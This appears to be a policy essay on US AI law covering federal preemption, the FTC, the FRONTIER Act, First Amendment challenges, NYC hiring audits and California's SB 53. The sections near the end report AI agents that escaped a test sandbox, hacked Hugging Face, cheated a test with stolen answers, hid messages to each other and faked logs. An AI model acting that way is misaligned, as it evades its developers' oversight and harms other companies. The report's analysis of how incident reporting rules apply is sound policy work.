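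An executive order has even less force against a state law, because it only instructs federal officials. The president can order them to sue a state or withhold a grant, but the state's law remains in effect unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

A clause in a 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI models and systems for ten years. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the removal a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose a moratorium.

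The moratorium would have suspended both broad and narrow state laws without replacing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this was unusual, because Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a substantive federal rule. Senators who wanted any AI regulation would have received nothing in exchange for their votes.

The industry still argues for a single standard in place of differing state rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's chief economist estimated preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Because that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, the estimate is less convincing than the complaint about differing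 rules.

President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recalls. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave these instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
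- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
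- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI.

The only state law Trump singled out in the order was Colorado's 2024 act, which he claimed might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That instruction was aimed at transparency statutes, and it fits awkwardly with the instruction to the FCC, since the First Amendment binds federal agencies as well as states.

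Within days of the order, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his objections to each federal move over the following year. He is right about the law, and the order's drafters seem to have known it, because they asked for lawsuits and legislation.

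The order has some practical force because it puts states' broadband money at risk, specifically the part of the BEAD programme's funding that does not pay for building networks. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the grant's purpose. A state could argue that Congress never made broadband money depend on AI policy. The order limits the penalty to what federal law allows, and a state's law would remain in force even if the state lost the money.

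On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges.

According to Just Security, the White House's main targets for preemption are state laws that require frontier developers to report or that might make them liable for catastrophic harm. It also discusses a preemption test that depends on whether a state law singles out AI systems, and warns that courts may read the test in ways legislators do not expect. For example, Illinois's HB 3773 amended a general civil rights statute, so a judge could treat its rule as part of a general law or as a clause that singles out AI.

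### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI. The FTC (2026) announced that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that customers expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers its outputs towards another aim deceives them. Ordinary errors, known as hallucinations, do not count because nobody designs them. The agency applies this argument even to a company that steers outputs to comply with a state law. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes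 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the agency reasons that Colorado's act could pressure companies to suppress accuracy to avoid disparate-impact liability, and concludes that the act conflicts with section 5 to that extent.

This is partly right, as the earlier hiring example shows. If the software firm lowers the cut-off for nurses from group B to raise their selection rate, but tells the hospital chain that its program ranks everyone by ability alone, that statement is false and the FTC could reasonably object to it. But the state's duty did not require the deceptive method, because the firm could instead have sold the more accurate second scorer, which also reduced the disparity.

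The FTC also concedes that a company may avoid deception by truthfully telling customers what its model is designed to do. If so, the company can adjust its scores, disclose the adjustment and obey both laws. The remaining argument for preemption is that the state law obstructs the purposes of section 5, but a ban on deception is a weak basis for displacing civil rights rules.

EPIC (2026) replied on 31 July that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law and had not shown how complying with such a law deceives anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the proposal exceeds section 5 and added that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026).

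The FTC's policy statement would not bind a court, even in final form. The law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. A court would test the theory if the FTC sued a company for deception and the company answered that state law had required its conduct.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal carries out the executive order, which singled out a Colorado act that the state has since revised. The revised act contains no duty to prevent disparate impact, so the FTC's reasoning now has little application in Colorado. It would apply more directly to Illinois's HB 3773, which bans discriminatory effects.

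### Two bills in Congress

Only Congress can settle the preemption question for all fifty states at once. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left laws on their use and deployment in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

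According to a partial list of affected laws from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. It would "federalize" the three frontier acts, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call observes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft borrowed many of the states' safety provisions but changed the penalties and the definition of a critical safety incident.

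The line between development and use would have caused disputes. Texas's HB 149 bans both developing and deploying AI with intent to discriminate, so it might have lost half of its main prohibition. Colorado's new law makes developers describe their training data to the businesses that buy their software. A court could see that as regulating either development or a sale.

Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter of 16 June that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance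 as written because of its sweeping preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. The sponsors promised a uniform national standard in Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They kept the 10^26 threshold but would have required more of developers than any state does:

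- The heavier duties would depend partly on spending. They would begin at $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, with revenue above $50 million.
- Developers would have to report stolen model weights whether or not anyone was hurt.
- A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate, as well as whether they had kept their promises.
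- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

In return, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for deployers and users, their protections for minors and their own procurement rules.

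Section 9(b) would reverse the advantage that narrow laws had in state legislatures. California's SB 947, which regulates employers' use of software, would survive, as would most of Colorado's SB 26-189. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not, if section 9(b) works as its sponsors intend, because they regulate the three areas that the bill would close to the states. These laws cover few companies and impose few duties, which made them easy for Congress to copy and then displace.

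However, the three states could argue that the obligations in their frontier laws are not "new", because they enacted those laws before the bill appeared. The summary from Trahan's office names all three statutes as targets, but a court would start with the text of the act and might give the summary little weight.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the bill's changes but objected that its preemption had no end date and would take effect immediately, while the market for outside verification would take years to develop. States would lose the power to add their own safeguards while the federal ones were not yet working. ARI also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

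States could still help enforce the federal law. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would let a state attorney general opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. California could sue over violations of a safety framework, but it could no longer decide what a framework must contain, and a weak federal case could delay California's own.

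### A floor, and who measures it

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that replaced the ban in section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reports. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

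A federal floor is easy to apply when the law sets a number. A state minimum wage of $15, for example, is clearly more protective than a federal one of $7.25. AI statutes are harder to compare because they have many parts, and one law can be stronger than another on some and weaker on others.

California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act differ in which developers they regulate most heavily and in what they require. California would put its heaviest duties on a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $400 million on AI development in three years, but not on one with $200 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion. The federal bill would do the reverse. It would also require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, but it does not mention whistleblowers, whom California protects.

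If a court compared the two laws as wholes, it would have to decide whether protection for whistleblowers outweighs a slower deadline, and neither law provides a way to weigh them. Comparing them provision by provision would be more workable. California would lose its 15-day deadline and keep its coverage of the first developer. This would protect people best, but companies would have to follow a mix of federal and state rules, which is the patchwork that CCIA wants to end.

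More disclosure may not always mean more protection. A state law that required developers to publish every detail of their safeguards would inform researchers but also help anyone trying to defeat the safeguards. A developer could argue that such a law falls below the federal floor.

Congress has taken different approaches to who decides whether a state law is protective enough to survive preemption. Under federal medical privacy law, "more stringent" state rules survive, and courts apply the definition of that term in federal regulations. For financial privacy, Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. If the new AI bill names no agency, judges will decide, most likely when a developer sues to stop a state from enforcing its law. If the bill gives the decision to the Commerce Department, an administration hostile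 to state AI laws could find that few of them qualify.

At a Washington panel on 1 December, Butler suggested that Congress instead match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts through ordinary preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Nobody would then need to rank the laws. A developer that reported an incident within 72 hours would also meet California's deadline, so the two deadlines would not conflict.

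Federal preemption legislation is not imminent, so lawsuits are the more immediate threat to state laws. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce a new bill. The Democrats' 56 senators are fewer than the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and their majorities in both chambers are too small to override a veto. Butler told the panel that he did not expect a president to sign such a bill within a year. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, was not confident that Congress could pass one in that time.

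### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205 before it could take effect. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case on xAI's side. The challenge raised four constitutional arguments.

**Equal protection.** The Justice Department alleged that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impacts by race and sex, and by exempting some uses of AI meant to advance diversity or redress past discrimination. The first claim assumes that companies would comply by treating people differently by race, as the hospital would if it set separate cut-offs. The Supreme Court applies its strictest test to racial classifications, and it struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

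Colorado had a good reply, since the act classified nobody by race and a company could look for a better scorer. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under federal housing law, although it warned that pressure to adopt quotas would raise serious constitutional questions. The exemption for diversity was harder to defend, but it only placed certain conduct outside the new act and left that conduct to older civil rights law. A court that objected to the exemption could have struck it out and kept the rest of the act.

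The free speech argument is that a model's outputs express its developer's choices, so a state that makes the developer change them compels speech. This argument has some force for a chatbot that writes essays about politics, but much less for a program that gives a nurse a score of 0.7 out of 1, because the state is then regulating what the hospital does with the score. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech.

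A law violates due process if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it requires. The act does not say which measure of fairness to use, which supported the claim that it was vague. But courts tolerate more vagueness in civil statutes than in criminal ones, and "reasonable care" has been a workable standard in negligence cases for well over a century. The vagueness argument may therefore persuade legislators to amend the act without persuading a judge to strike it down.

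**Interstate commerce.** Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or imposing burdens on interstate trade that are clearly out of proportion to the local benefits. Developers usually sell one product nationwide, so a Colorado rule could affect what customers in Ohio receive. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farmers were outside the state. Colorado's act treated local and outside companies alike and protected Colorado residents, so the Commerce Clause argument was probably the weakest of the four.

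No court weighed any of these arguments. The parties agreed to an order under which the attorney general held off enforcement, and the legislature replaced the act in May. The agreed order shows only that both sides preferred to wait. The suit may well have helped the act's opponents in the legislature, but it set no precedent. If the Justice Department's main argument is correct, it also threatens Illinois's HB 3773 and many older state laws on disparate impact that have nothing to do with AI.

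### The weak point of disclosure laws

A law that only requires disclosure avoids most of the equal protection dispute, but it directly raises the free speech question, because the First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. How strictly a court examines the requirement depends on what the company must disclose.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

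Other rules on commercial speech usually face the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without restricting or compelling more speech than necessary. If the compelled statement is not commercial speech, the law generally faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states seldom manage to do.

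The choice of test therefore decides many cases. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about services the clinics did not provide and because abortion is a controversial subject.

Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more relevant to AI legislation. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state opinions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court reached a similar conclusion about a law that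 made online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content.

A developer relying on these cases would have a better chance against some parts of the frontier acts than others. The basic release report and incident reports are plainly factual, and the state also keeps incident reports confidential. The safety framework is easier to challenge because the developer has to explain when it would consider a capability catastrophic and what it would do about it. The developer could argue that experts disagree about those risks and that the state is forcing it to take a side.

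States would answer that testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a technical matter, unlike defining hate speech. They could also point out that developers choose their own thresholds under these acts, and that companies have long had to describe business risks to investors. This defense is stronger for measured capabilities than for forecasts about models evading control. The impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 act faced a similar problem.

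xAI has already tested disclosure in court. In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal district court refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the law during the case, and xAI appealed.

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair. If the court refuses, the law stays in force, but the court has not finally decided whether it is constitutional. An appeals court may also reverse the refusal, as the Ninth Circuit did in *X Corp. v. Bonta* after the district court denied an injunction.

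The trade secret argument is weaker against the frontier acts, because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The companies best placed to sue over SB 53 may also be reluctant to. Anthropic endorsed the law, and a developer that already publishes a framework voluntarily would struggle to show that being required to publish one harms it much.

### Which laws are exposed to which attack

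| Design | Main exposure | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid disparate impact: Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced), Illinois HB 3773 | Equal protection; the FTC's theory of deception | Existing disparate-impact law, and methods of compliance that classify nobody by race |
| Ban on intentional discrimination: Texas HB 149 | A federal ban on regulating AI development | Overlap with long-standing civil rights law |
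| Rules for businesses that use AI: California SB 947, Colorado SB 26-189 | Vague terms; compelled notices | Notices that state simple facts; the FRONTIER Act's exceptions for deployers |
| Frontier reporting: California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | An act of Congress; compelled speech in frameworks and risk assessments | Floor preemption; factual content and confidential reports |
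| Training-data summaries: California AB 2013 | Compelled speech; trade secrets | *Zauderer*, if a court treats the summaries as factual |

Federal preemption and a First Amendment ruling would also have different effects. If Congress displaced SB 53 with something like the FRONTIER Act, developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents, and would face higher penalties for failing to. If the Supreme Court held that compelled safety frameworks violate the First Amendment, neither Congress nor any state could simply enact the requirement again. A state could still forbid lies about safety, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, but a developer could avoid liability by publishing nothing.

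## What disclosure laws achieve in practice

A company can comply with most disclosure laws by changing only its website. Legislators hope disclosure will also lead job applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, companies to fix problems they would be embarrassed to publish, or officials to learn enough to write better rules. New York City's law on hiring tools, which has a longer record than the state laws described so far, has had discouraging results.

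### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

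The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, using the calculation behind the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The hospital chain in the earlier example could publish its scorer's ratio of 0.61 and keep using the scorer, though older discrimination law would still apply. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it.

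*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for the audits about five months after the law took effect, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (3 percent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 published audits in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, more than double the earlier count but still very few for a city with so many employers.

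### Why nobody can count the violations

An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to audit, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If all of them did, 5 percent complied. If half did, about 9 percent complied, and if only the 18 with audits did, every employer covered by the law complied.

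The problem comes largely from a narrow definition. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under a rule from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, a score meets that definition only if it is the sole factor in the decision, weighs more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. Suppose the hospital chain gives its scorer 40 percent of the weight, an interview 30 percent and references 30 percent. The law covers the scorer. If the chain swaps the weights of the scorer and the interview, the law no longer covers it, even though the software and the nurses' scores are unchanged. Candidates cannot see the weights. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and it gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision.

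Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law does not require them to publish. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Suppose the hospital's lawyers think publishing the ratio of 0.61 would add a one in ten chance of a discrimination suit costing $2 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $200,000. If not publishing carries a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine for a year, its expected cost is about $11,000. The city relied on complaints to find violations, and the researchers knew of none when they published.

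The same incentive makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of those in *Null Compliance* had ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are mostly fair or that employers with bad results kept them private. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get ratios above 0.8. If 15 of those 50 publish and only one of the other 50 does, 15 of the 16 public reports look good. *Null Compliance* concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

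The law did little for the job seekers it was supposed to inform. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same study, says that they cannot realistically find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who found an employer's audit would not know how a human reviewer compares, since no law requires employers to publish their managers' biases.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that his audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the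 department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

These figures suggest that at least some employers that disclosed nothing were not complying with the law, but they count only potential violations in a small sample of 32 companies. According to a newsletter from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. An agency that looks for violations by reading disclosures will miss employers that disclose nothing. The department has promised improvements since the audit, but all the figures here predate them.

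### California's summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to develop their systems. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it included personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic (computer-generated) data.

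*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill's requirements became vaguer. The version introduced in January 2024 applied to AI in general, and a legislative committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was built on. Early amendments added to the list of disclosures. Then opponents objected that the requirements were technically difficult, that key terms were vague, and that competitors would learn trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", let developers give ranges instead of exact counts, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. Late in the process, they limited the bill to generative AI.

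That last change was a significant loss for one of the bill's supporters, the California Labor Federation. It had backed AB 2013 because it thought workers should know what data was used to train systems that judge their performance or job applications. Many of those systems only produce scores, so the final law probably doesn't cover them.

OpenAI posted a short statement listing broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three. xAI went to court instead. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the published summaries is specific enough to protect anyone's data or change how developers train.

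They attribute this to three gaps, which they also call fallacies. The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She learns nothing useful from a statement that the data may include copyrighted work, which is probably true of every large developer. She would need to be able to search the training data, which none of the policies in the paper requires. A description of the data is also a poor guide to whether a model is biased. Developers can train a fair model on skewed data by giving more weight to underrepresented examples, and representative data do not guarantee a fair model.

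The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often compare it with nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point to weak enforcement of those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

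AB 2013 is even weaker because it names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would have to use California's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that the missing disclosure itself, rather than the use of her work, cost her money. A developer that describes its data candidly may give copyright owners evidence for a much larger lawsuit. Officials would also struggle to catch a false summary, since nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset by querying the finished model.

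Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. American home buyers can face fifty different disclosure forms, and most cannot absorb them. Someone who objects to training on copyrighted books may find that every capable model relies on them, so she has no alternative to switch to. Companies can also respond by changing the label instead of the product. After a law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because wrongly declaring sesame is less risky for a company than failing to declare it.

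Shen and colleagues' evidence on impact comes mostly from disclosures about food, loans and privacy. AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote, so they were predicting its impact more than measuring it, and the first round of summaries may not be typical. Their objections to the law's specification and enforcement are stronger because they follow from the statute's text. They recommend giving each disclosure law one clear purpose and a standard format, and writing the disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else.

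### SB 53's first year

SB 53 answers some of these criticisms because it names an enforcer and binds large developers to the frameworks they publish. But outsiders can tell little about how well companies have complied. California keeps no register of covered developers to compare with the published frameworks. The state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so there is no official public count of them. Legislators and the governor can see incident reports, though possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025).

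Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Its September article mentions no lawsuit or penalty under the act, and no public record of one in the preceding months has turned up.

The best-documented accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety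 law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

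The dispute shows that a published framework has some use. Without one, the Midas Project would have had no text to quote, and without SB 53, OpenAI would have been defending a voluntary promise instead of its compliance with the law. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and supplied the evidence that it had complied. An outside auditor with access to the tests could at least have checked that evidence.

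Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments had by then narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, a change that Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

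KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies, found in its most recent AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 permits such changes and may encourage them by making promises enforceable. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, and nobody has separated its effect from the law's.

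### Whether the 2026 incidents were reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the act also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic and Meta models.

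Nobody died or suffered injury, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through that clause in July and found doubt at every step:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But public accounts did not then show whether they had tried to hide it, and they may simply have used every means available.
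- **The exception for tests.** The act excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exception arguably did not apply. (KQED reported that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which seems to stretch the wording.)
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest part to satisfy, because the harm was limited and a long way from mass casualties.

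The first doubt is now smaller. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave his view, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks much more like deceiving the developer. A lawyer could still dispute the degree of risk, but the case for a mandatory report is stronger than before.

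Arnold and Llerena object to the clause's design as well as its result. A developer must establish that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk increased before it knows whether it must report, but officials want reports so that they can investigate such questions. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

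A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services responded to the criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable because trivial reports could overwhelm a small office, but the reports are short. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the narrow definition for more demanding disclosures and letting companies report less urgent events periodically.

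The public knows a lot about the July incident mainly because the victim went public and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. A company that stayed silent would have left the state with much less information. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced his own investigation, which could cover both.

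### Whether narrow laws grow

Supporters often defend a narrow law as a first step. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a careful version of the argument. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report does not present the act as sufficient. It says California still needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. (Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have some stake in it.)

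This works only if the law produces the evidence. In the most important case so far, legislators learned what had happened from two companies and a nonprofit, none of which acted because SB 53 required it.

The incident changed OpenAI's position. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. These duties would regulate conduct and go deeper than anything in the existing act. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* appeared on 24 August, a week before the legislature's session ended, which left little time for a bill. The Carnegie report was still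 calling for better incident reporting in November.

Examples of requirements expanding from one state to the next are easier to find, since Illinois enacted the yearly audits that California had dropped. California had planned to start its audits late so that a new industry of AI auditors would have time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

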